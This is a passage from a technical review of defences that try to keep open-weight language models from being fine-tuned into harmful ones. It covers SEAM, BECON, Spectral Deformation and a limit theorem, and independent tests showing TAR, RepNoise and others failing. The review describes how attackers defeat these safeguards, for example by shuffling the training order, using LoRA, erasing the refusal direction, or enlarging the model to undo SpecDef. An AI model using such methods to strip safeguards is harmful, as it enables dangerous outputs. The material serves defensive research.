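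Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the error on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the error on ordinary ones. A step of harmful training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, which changes the error on ordinary text by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b.$$

Suppose $g_a = (3, 4)$ and $\eta = 0.01$. One step lowers the harmful error by about 0.25. If $g_b = (4, 3)$, the same step also lowers the ordinary error by about 0.24. But if $g_b = (-4, -3)$, the ordinary error rises by about 0.24, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks almost as fast as it learns to be harmful.

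SEAM trains the model toward the latter case by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\cos(g_a, g_b).$$

The last term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is lowest when they point in opposite directions. The unlearning term raises the error on harmful answers, so an attack needs more steps to succeed, and each extra step damages the model further. The refusal term trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps the unlearning from ruining the model before anyone attacks it.

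To minimize the cosine, the developer has to know how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. That information is in the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for a language model. Wang and colleagues avoid computing it by measuring the gradient again after a tiny move $\epsilon$ in a chosen direction $\delta$:

$$H\delta \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon\delta) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

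Even so, SEAM takes about three times as long to train as it does without the cosine term.

### How well the trap works

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps, at five learning rates. A classifier scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, which was 51.6 for the original model and 50.8 for the SEAM model before any attack. These are averages over 20 runs:

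| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, original | Ability, original | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 times as high | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 times | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 times | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 times | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the two highest rates, the SEAM model did little better than guessing on the tests. In the sample answers from one of these attacks, it wrote strings of unconnected words. The cosine term seems to cause this. When the researchers cut its weight $\beta$ to a hundredth of the usual value, the attack at five times the lowest rate succeeded, with a harmfulness score of 67.5 and an ability score of 47.3.

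Users could still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 94.4% on film reviews (94.0% for the original model) and 17.3% on school mathematics (18.8% for the original). To test whether harmless data that looks dangerous would set off the trap, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts. Its ability didn't fall, and it wrongly refused fewer safe requests than before.

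The SEAM model sometimes resisted an attack without self-destructing. When harmful examples made up 20% of otherwise ordinary data, harmfulness reached 76.6 in the original model but only 9.5 in the SEAM model, whose ability stayed at 50.8. The protection here must have come from something other than collapse, perhaps the unlearning and refusal terms.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 while its ability is above 30. None of their main attacks on Llama-2 met that standard, but three of their additional tests did:

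| Test | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, kinds of harm left out of the defense | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4 | 17.5 | 40.4 |

These failures are narrow, and SEAM still reduced harmfulness a lot in each case. It also lowered ability scores more in the newer models. Before any attack, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.5 without SEAM and 55.2 with it.

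An attacker who wants a working model will look for training that lowers both errors at once. This is possible unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the example above, $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, -3)$ are nearly opposite, but moving the weights along $(1, -1)$ lowers both errors. Wang and colleagues tried attacks that also rewarded the model for doing well on ordinary data. As they increased that reward, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and ability from 42.7 to 44.6. Both changes favored the attacker, though the attacks still failed by the researchers' standard. The reward for ordinary data was never large, and the researchers leave stronger attacks of this kind to future work.

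They also tried and failed to repair a wrecked model with 10,000 further examples. An attacker doesn't need to repair the model, though, because they can start again from a clean copy.

SEAM does nothing against tampering that involves no training, because there is no gradient for it to oppose. Erasing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified made the SEAM model comply with 98% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for the original. Further training on longer and more varied refusals lowered the SEAM model's rate to 36%.

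*SDD* (2025) introduces Self-Degraded Defense, which has the same goal as SEAM but a simpler method. The developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with well-written but unrelated text. If an attacker then trains the model on harmful answers, those replies become less likely, and the model's general ability declines markedly too. The developer does not need to control the angle between two gradients, as SEAM requires.

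### Curvature and the largest stable learning rate

The other way to hinder an attacker is to make harmful training slow. How fast a model can train depends on the curvature of the error, which is how quickly the error's slope changes as the weights change.

Take a single weight $w$ with the error $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. The slope is $cw$, so one training step turns $w$ into

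$$(1 - \eta c)\,w.$$

If $c = 100$, a learning rate of 0.01 takes $w$ to its best value of zero in one step. A rate above 0.02 makes $w$ larger in magnitude at every step, and training diverges. In general, the learning rate must stay below $2/c$.

The direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of a model's weights. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. At a learning rate of 0.01, training reaches the minimum in the first direction after one step, but the remaining distance in the second shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the curvature in the first direction were 10,000, the learning rate would have to be about 100 times lower, and the second direction would need about 46,000 steps.

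The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, $\kappa$. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) proposed raising this ratio for harmful tasks before release, and tested the idea on linear models and image models. The proposal relies on a standard result for errors with a single lowest point $\theta^*$:

$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert\theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert^2.$$

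When $\kappa$ is large, the right-hand side shrinks very slowly.

### Steps that suffice and steps that an attack needs

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, extended this approach to large language models. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. The paper uses the smoothness constant $L$, which is at least as large as the greatest curvature that training can meet. If $D$ is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal, two standard bounds on the number of steps $k$ are

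$$k_{\text{general}} = \frac{L^2 D^2}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad k_{\text{Nesterov}} = \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}} - 1.$$

The general bound applies to ordinary gradient descent on any smooth error, and $\epsilon$ is the slope at which training counts as finished. The other bound is for Nesterov's method, which carries momentum from one step to the next. It requires a bowl-shaped (convex) error, and $\epsilon$ is then how far the error may remain above its minimum. With $D = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bounds are:

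| Bound | $L = 1$ | $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| General | 2,500 steps | 25,000,000 steps |
| Nesterov | 9 steps | 99 steps |

Raising $L$ a hundredfold multiplies the general bound by 10,000, but it multiplies the bound for Nesterov's method by only about 10. The benefit of extra curvature therefore depends heavily on how the attacker trains.

Rosati and colleagues call both bounds lower bounds on the number of steps an attack needs, but their proofs show only that training is certain to finish within $k$ steps. It may finish much sooner. For example, training the single weight with curvature 100 from $w = 1$ takes one step, although the general bound is 25 million.

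Nesterov's bound is somewhat more informative, because no method that uses only gradients can improve on its rate for every convex error function. But this limit concerns the hardest such functions, and fine-tuning a language model on harmful text may be much easier. Higher curvature therefore doesn't guarantee slow training, even though it removes a guarantee of fast training.

### Adding a plateau

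Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, published in November, make the same objection to the condition number. They look for a bound in the more useful direction, one that shows how much of the attacker's task must remain. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between the harmful error after $t$ steps and its minimum. For most stable learning rates and $\kappa > 2$, they derive

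$$\Delta_{t+1} \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t+1)} \Delta_0 \;-\; c \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t-i)} \lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate and the curvature. A large $\kappa$ keeps the first term large. But if the slopes $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)$ are steep, the second term cancels it and the bound says nothing. Training is certain to be slow only if the condition number is high and the harmful error is also nearly flat, a region that Nguyen and colleagues call a plateau.

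BECON adds both conditions to ordinary safety training. To create the plateau, it penalizes how much a single small harmful step would reduce the harmful error, as Booster does, and gives more weight to the examples that change most. To raise the condition number, it approximates curvature with the gradients of small batches of harmful text, which takes little compute. It then makes the largest gradients larger and the smallest smaller.

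The plateau contributes most of the benefit. After ordinary safety training, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on school mathematics with 20% harmful examples led it to give harmful answers 23.9% of the time. Raising the condition number alone lowered this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%.

An attacker with the weights can train on nothing but harmful data and for much longer. These are the rates of harmful answers after such attacks on Llama-2-7B:

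| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON was the best defense against short attacks, RepNoise did better at 20 and 50 passes, and by 100 passes the three differed little. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. This fits their theory. The bound requires small slopes at every step of the attack, but BECON flattens the error only around the released weights. The bound also assumes that curvature is positive in every direction, which is not true of language models in general.

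BECON also delayed relearning. The researchers made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology with a standard method, then fine-tuned it on the removed material for three passes. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from 26% to 51%, but stayed at 26% when the unlearning had included BECON. In a separate test with 60 relearning examples, the score was 63% without BECON and 36% with it. BECON lowered Llama-2's scores on two commonsense and science tests by about 4 points each and left its MMLU score almost unchanged.

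### Spectral Deformation

BECON can raise curvature only by a limited amount because it does so through training. Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), a method from Rosati and colleagues, needs no training and is designed to raise curvature by any amount without changing the model's answers.

It works on the singular values of a weight matrix, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. SpecDef multiplies the largest ones by a factor $\alpha$, which might be 10,000, to give a new set $\tilde\Sigma$. It then adds a layer next to the matrix that shrinks the output by the same factors:

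$$\underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top}_{\text{added layer}}\;\underbrace{U\tilde\Sigma V^\top}_{\text{enlarged matrix}} = U\Sigma V^\top = W.$$

The two layers together do what the original matrix did, apart from rounding errors. In tests of Llama-3.1-8B, scores changed by at most one percentage point even when $\alpha$ was a billion. Editing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, took less than 15 seconds.

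Training behaves very differently, because it changes each layer separately. Suppose that a model's output is the product of two weights and an attacker trains it to produce 2 instead of 1, with the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{output} - 2)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Version | Weights before | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
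| SpecDef, $\alpha = 1{,}000$ | 1,000 and 0.001 | 1 | 1,000.0001 and 100.001 | about 100,000 |

The ordinary version makes steady progress. In the other version, the large weight makes the slope for the small weight 1,000 times as steep and then multiplies the resulting change by another 1,000, so the output overshoots by a wide margin.

The attacker can avoid this by lowering the learning rate. At a rate of one millionth, the SpecDef version reaches 2 in a single step, while the ordinary version barely moves. SpecDef therefore has to force the rate so low that the rest of the model can't learn. Rosati and colleagues found that many language models learn almost nothing at rates below about one millionth, partly because such small updates are lost to rounding. That would suggest an $\alpha$ of around a million, though smaller factors were often enough. If $\alpha$ is too small, SpecDef can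 speed up harmful training, as it does in this example and as the researchers also observed in real models.

### Tests of SpecDef

In the main tests, SpecDef enlarged the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. Rosati and colleagues stopped each attack when the model passed 60% on the harmful task or its perplexity on ordinary text doubled. They call this doubling "divergence" and count it as a success for the defense, because the attacker has broken the model.

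The first SpecDef experiment used a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's WMDP-Bio score above 60% in an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, every run diverged at all five learning rates, usually within ten steps, and the average scores ended between 19% and 22%. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, some runs at the lowest learning rate did not diverge.

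Refusals were harder to protect. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers, an $\alpha$ of 10,000 made every run diverge at only one of the five learning rates. At the lowest rate, at least one of the three runs passed the 60% mark within 20 steps without diverging, compared with 293 steps for the attack without SpecDef. The classifier sometimes mistakes broken text for harmful text, so this result may overstate the failure, but it looks like the speed-up that a small $\alpha$ can cause. Raising $\alpha$ to a million made every run diverge at every rate.

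GPT-OSS-20B gave a similar result under LoRA. Its safeguards lasted 193 to 580 steps without SpecDef. At $\alpha = 1{,}000$, some attacks still succeeded at two of the three learning rates, but at $\alpha = 10{,}000$ every attack diverged.

On the unlearned Llama model, Rosati and colleagues tested three optimizers that might cope better because they estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to suit it. All runs with Sophia diverged at $\alpha = 1{,}000$, all runs with AdaHessian at 10,000 and all runs with Muon at 100,000. Muon did best, and in some cases it relearned the material faster with a small $\alpha$ than with no defense. The researchers think these optimizers fail because their curvature estimates are too rough for such extreme values.

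In these results, SpecDef breaks models during training more than it slows training down. It resembles SEAM in this respect, except that it reacts to any data rather than only to harmful data. A hospital that fine-tuned a SpecDef model on its own records would break it, just as an attacker would. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later work might tie the enlarged singular values to particular kinds of data.

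### The limit theorem

The same paper proves a limit on its approach. An attacker who understands the defense can restore fast training, but this makes the model larger in proportion to how much the attacker needs to reduce the defense's effect.

The proof assumes that the attacker can change the weights freely, that the training data stay within some fixed size, and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices, such as activation functions and normalization, can't magnify signals or slopes without limit. Standard language models roughly satisfy these conditions, with some technical qualifications for attention layers. Rosati and colleagues show that under these assumptions, a developer who wants to raise curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs unchanged has to do it through the weight matrices.

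They then show that if the largest singular value in the model is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by making the model at most about $k$ times as large. If $M$ is a million, a model twice the size brings it down to 1,000, one three times the size to 100, and one six times the size to 10. The developer can choose a larger $M$ for free, but the attacker's cost rises only with its logarithm. Squaring $M$ from a million to a trillion merely doubles the size the attacker needs.

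Rosati and colleagues measured the resources needed to undo SpecDef on a small model, SmolLM2-360M, after applying the defense to all its layers. The attack required a model about 4 times as large for $\alpha = 100{,}000$, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, they had enough computing power to test only one edited layer, and the attack worked there too. A tenfold increase in model size would be a real obstacle for someone fine-tuning the largest open-weight models on a small budget, but not for a company or a government.

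The theorem gives an amount of effort that is sufficient for an attack, so attacks that need less effort may exist. For SpecDef they probably do, because the researchers did not try to disguise the edit, and they note that an attacker who recognizes it could undo it directly.

Rosati and colleagues present the result as ruling out security guarantees from any method that works by slowing convergence, but the proof covers only methods that raise curvature through the weights. A developer might also start the attacker far from the goal or trap training in a bad region, and they argue against both options using earlier research, not the theorem. They also found that TAR, RepNoise and other earlier defenses leave the singular values close to those of the original model. Those methods must therefore resist training in some other way, though none of them withstood relearning at every learning rate.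 Nguyen and colleagues cite the theorem as a possible reason why BECON, TAR and RepNoise all end up at similar levels of harm, but the singular value measurements make that explanation doubtful for TAR and RepNoise.

The theorem doesn't cover SEAM either. SEAM depends on the direction of harmful training, not its speed, so restoring fast training would only make the model collapse sooner. No comparable proof exists for or against SEAM.

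### Accidents and determined adversaries

Rosati and colleagues distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, and security, where somebody is. Innocent fine-tuning is a safety problem, and so is reinforcement learning whose rewards happen to favor unsafe behavior. The limit theorem doesn't matter in these cases, because nobody will enlarge the model to get around the safeguard.

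Slowing harmful training can be useful for safety. BECON kept harmful answers below 4% in the mathematics test with 20% harmful data while still letting the model learn the task. SpecDef is a poorer fit because innocent users usually want their fine-tuning to succeed. It would suit a developer who wants people to run a model but not train it further.

Rosati and colleagues expect that even a substantial training cost would deter only people with little skill or money, and those people can download a copy that someone else has modified. They suggest looking instead at controls from traditional computer security, such as hardware that verifies what it is running and encryption that allows only certain computations. These controls would restrict what people can do with the weights, which an open release normally does not.

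## How the safeguards fare in independent tests

Most results so far come from the researchers who invented each safeguard. When outsiders repeat the tests or run harder ones, the safeguards usually do worse.

A claim of tamper resistance is hard to establish because it covers every attack within some budget, and one success disproves it. Developers typically try a few dozen attacks and run each of them once or a few times. An attacker can run as many as the budget allows and keep the best result. If a single run has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is

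$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 67\%.$$

An attack that works only 5% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 tries. A developer who ran such an attack once would probably see it fail and record that the safeguard withstood it.

### Repeating the developers' own attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested RepNoise, which pushes hidden states on harmful text toward noise, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. They chose these two because the developers had stated clearly which attacks each safeguard covered. They tested the developers' released models, mostly with attacks that the developers claimed the safeguards could withstand.

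In their first test of RepNoise, Qi and colleagues changed only the order of the training examples. The original code always used the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. They reproduced the published scores with that order, then ran each attack five times with different orders. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

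TAR had the same problem. Its developers had reported that two attacks left the WMDP-Bio score near the 25% expected from guessing, and that a third raised it to about 45%. In five runs of each attack, with the training data in a different order each time, the highest score for every attack was above 60%. The model scored about 70% before unlearning.

The results also depend on the software that runs the attack. Both groups of developers had written their own training code. When Qi and colleagues switched to a standard program from Hugging Face, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. A flaw in the original RepNoise code may partly explain this. It trained the model to predict the questions and the filler that makes all examples the same length, as well as the harmful answers, which weakened the attack. The researchers also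 found that 75.3% of the test requests appeared in the data used for both the defense and the attack, so the original test was a poor measure of how the model handles unfamiliar requests.

A slightly different training schedule turned an unreliable attack on TAR into one that worked every time. In the attacks that TAR had resisted, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients moved the weights so far that they broke the model, and that the new schedule avoided this. If they are right, some of TAR's resistance came from making training unstable at the start. SpecDef deliberately makes training far more unstable, whereas an ordinary precaution was enough to prevent the instability with TAR.

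### Scores that hide what a model knows

A low test score can also mislead before anyone fine-tunes the model. Testers usually give a model the WMDP-Bio questions as plain text and check which of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% this way. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, it tended to answer in sentences, so they had people and GPT-4o identify the option chosen in each answer. Its score rose above 45%.

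The second version of TAR didn't have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR models answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused. TAR's developers had not looked for either side effect.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on data they shouldn't have been able to relearn it from, as Deeb and Roger had done with unrelated facts. Training the RepNoise model on 100 examples with no harmful requests largely restored its harmful answers. Training the TAR model on the harmless text its developers had used to preserve its general ability largely restored its WMDP-Bio score. That text is about biology, so the model may have learned a few of the answers from it, but it is unlikely to have learned most of them that way. The simplest explanation is that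 the knowledge was still in the weights.

Averages can hide a failure as well. Tamirisa and colleagues originally summarized TAR's resistance in biology as an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these used the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which defeated most of the protection. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a score of 28% and the other two raise it to 68%. The average is

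$$\frac{26 \times 28 + 2 \times 68}{28} \approx 31\%,$$

which looks like a success, although anyone who tries LoRA gets the knowledge back. Adding more attacks of a kind that fails would bring the average down further without making the model any safer.

Qi and colleagues recommend repeating every attack with several random orders, reporting the worst result and making narrower claims. They compare such claims to burglary ratings for safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a language model would cover only specified kinds of attack, amounts of data and numbers of steps.

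### How the developers responded

TAR's developers accepted much of the criticism. As described earlier, they corrected two mistakes and now claim that TAR withstands hundreds of fine-tuning steps, not thousands. That is still better than an older unlearning method, which Tamirisa and colleagues found began to fail in fewer than 20 steps of a similar attack.

Their corrected results average each attack over three random orders. This is more reliable than a single run, but an attacker would keep the most successful of the three, so the published figures may still make the safeguards look somewhat stronger than they are.

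TAR's history fits a pattern that Casper and colleagues describe, in which developers report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps and outside testers find resistance to several hundred at most. TAR's original tests were among the most extensive anyone had run on such a safeguard, and nothing suggests that its developers were careless by the field's standards. The tests still missed a weakness that appeared when other people shuffled the data.

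### A common test for 21 models

Even careful tests are hard to compare when each group picks its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* applies the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Two kinds are benign fine-tuning, with and without LoRA. Six are malicious fine-tuning, including training in other languages and training with jailbreak prompts. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights.

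An automated search tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. The result was the most harmful model that lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced a model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. The researchers used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing, so chance could move a score of 45% by about two points. The limit at that score is 4.5 points, so some of the winning models may have lost slightly more ability than the rules allowed.

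All 21 models failed, with the worst attack on each raising its harmfulness above 0.74. The worst attacks on undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights raised harmfulness to between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was a form of fine-tuning that incorporates jailbreak prompts. It produced an average harmfulness of 0.84 and did the most damage to 14 of the models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, or 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker gains very little from knowing the best method.

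Larger models were no more resistant to tampering in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning with LoRA on 64 harmful examples, harmfulness scores reached 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8B counterparts. The larger models may score as more harmful partly because they write better answers. Answer quality also seems to explain why the chat versions of Llama 3 became slightly more harmful than the base versions, since both refused about equally often after tampering but the chat versions gave more useful replies.

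### Defended models in the same test

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added safeguard, each released by the safeguard's developers. The safeguards included circuit breakers, CRL, TAR and training with disturbed hidden states. Most of them gave almost no protection against hostile tampering. With CRL, for example, the worst result was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Samuel Simko, who led the work on CRL, is also one of the researchers behind *TamperBench*, so CRL's poor result did not come from a rival group.

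CRL did lower average harmfulness after innocent fine-tuning, from 0.35 to 0.26. Both figures probably overstate the harmfulness in ordinary use, because here too the search picked the most harmful of 40 settings, which no innocent user would do.

TAR was the only one of the five safeguards that clearly lowered the worst harmfulness score, by 0.12, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since the harmfulness score depends partly on the quality of an answer, a model this weak would score lower even if it never refused. The 0.12 drop may therefore reflect TAR's damage to the model as much as its resistance to tampering. The limit on lost ability doesn't correct for this, because it compares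 each tampered model with its own score before the attack.

A released model might also be a poor example of its method, so the researchers applied seven safeguards themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used the settings each method's developers recommended. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness after attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and attacks still brought average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

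### What improves under a weaker attack

Several of these methods, including Booster, were not designed to withstand training on only harmful data. *TamperBench* therefore includes a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. The researchers tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR against this attack, then searched again for the attack settings that did the most harm.

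| Model and safeguard | Harmfulness without the safeguard | Harmfulness with the tuned safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The result for Qwen is a large improvement, and it held when the attacker searched again. Tuning also made the safeguards less damaging in five of six cases. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 points after tuning, compared with 14 before. But the same tuned safeguards were practically useless against the full-strength LoRA attack, with harmfulness of at least 0.82 for all of them.

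A safeguard like this could suit a company that fine-tunes closed models for customers and controls the training. It would also help an innocent user whose dataset is slightly contaminated. But a developer needs to know roughly which attack to expect in order to choose the right settings, and Booster's uneven results on Qwen and Llama suggest that the developer would have to test each model separately.

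### Relearning at different speeds

*TamperBench* examines only refusal. The broadest comparison for unlearning is in the 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues that introduced SpecDef. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology by various methods, stopping when a model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio or after about 500 steps. They used five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs. ELM, GradDiff and the three methods with NPO in their names are other unlearning methods.

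| Method | Score before relearning | Steps to 60%, four higher learning rates | Lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 10–30 | 93 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 20–33 | 120 steps |
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 23–33 | about 300 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 23–40 | 56% at the end |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30–40 | 47% at the end |
| SimNPO | 34% | 30–63 | 50% at the end |
| NPO | 28% | 40–66 | 51% at the end |
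| NPO-SAM | 28% | 43–73 | 46% at the end |
| GradDiff | 23% | 50–223 | 44% at the end |
| TAR | 29% | 66–126 | 31% at the end |

The model with no unlearning is the right baseline because it also needs some training to reach 60%. At the four higher learning rates, RMU made the attack only 1.3 to 2.3 times as long as the baseline. TAR made it 3 to 7 times as long, the most consistent improvement in the table. GradDiff's figure of 223 averages at least one run that never reached the target with others that were much faster. In a separate entry, a model pretrained on filtered data lasted 126 steps at the highest learning rate, about twice as long as TAR.

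Most of the methods withstood the attacks at the lowest learning rate, but this is weak evidence of resistance. The distance that training can move the weights is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. At the lowest rate, 510 steps cover about as much distance as 17 steps at the highest rate, which would not have been enough to defeat any of the unlearned models either. An attacker would choose a higher rate and still end up with a usable model, since none of the successful attacks doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

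TAR lasted about 500 steps in its developers' tests, but no more than 126 in Rosati and colleagues' tests at the four higher learning rates. The tests used different Llama models and probably different data and batch sizes, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a step count means little without the settings used. Rosati and colleagues were proposing a new method, which gave them an interest in showing that older ones fail, though Rosati's own earlier method, RepNoise, was among those that failed.

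All of these comparisons use fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is too narrow a test for open-weight models, and some safeguards built against fine-tuning do fail against tampering that involves no training.

### Scoring a whole attack

A test that measures a model only before and after an attack can't distinguish a safeguard that fails at once from one that lasts almost to the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a score that takes the whole attack into account. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and pause every 100 steps to measure its safety $S$, which is its error rate on WMDP-Bio, and its capability $C$, which is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score is the area under the curve of their product, divided by the length $T$ of the attack:

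$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose that two models have a capability of 0.6 throughout. Both start with a safety of 0.7 and end at 0.3, but one holds out for 400 steps and the other fails within 100:

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product for the model that fails late | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Product for the model that fails early | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

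To find the area, one averages the measurements at the two ends of each 100-step interval. The model that fails late averages 0.42 in four intervals and 0.30 in one, for a score of 0.396. The other model averages 0.30 in one interval and 0.18 in four, for a score of 0.204. Comparing only the first and last measurements would rate the two models equally.

A capable model can do well on this score with no safeguard at all. A model that always gets 55% on WMDP-Bio and 70% on the general tests scores 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.316, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with no special protection against tampering, scored highest at 0.358.

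Three of the models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The version trained under disturbed hidden states scored 0.321, which the researchers describe as better than the undefended model. The difference is 0.005, but changing only the attack's batch size shifted the undefended model's score by 0.022. Circuit breakers scored 0.297, and TAR came last with 0.145.

TAR scored low because its capability averaged only 0.144 over the attack. TAR's average safety was 0.917, equivalent to scoring 8% on a test where random guessing would get 25%. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would score higher, so the TAR model probably often failed to give a valid answer. *TamperBench* also found that TAR had trouble with answer formats. This kind of problem is easier to see when safety and capability are plotted as separate curves instead of multiplied into one score.

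### Tampering as a way to measure risk

Researchers can also use tampering to learn what a model can do. Prompt tests reveal only the failures that testers happen to trigger, so they may miss the worst ones. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues compared prompt attacks with attacks that change weights or hidden states. The success of the tampering attacks helped to predict the success of prompt attacks outside the comparison, usually with a more cautious estimate. Fine-tuning also took no more than 16 steps to undo the best unlearning methods they tested.

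Testing whether fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards is useful even for a closed model that no outsider will ever fine-tune. If brief training brings a dangerous ability back, the ability is still in the model, and a future prompt could reach it. The test can overstate this risk, because fine-tuning may expose abilities that no prompt would.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tampered with its gpt-oss models before release, training them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. They were at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

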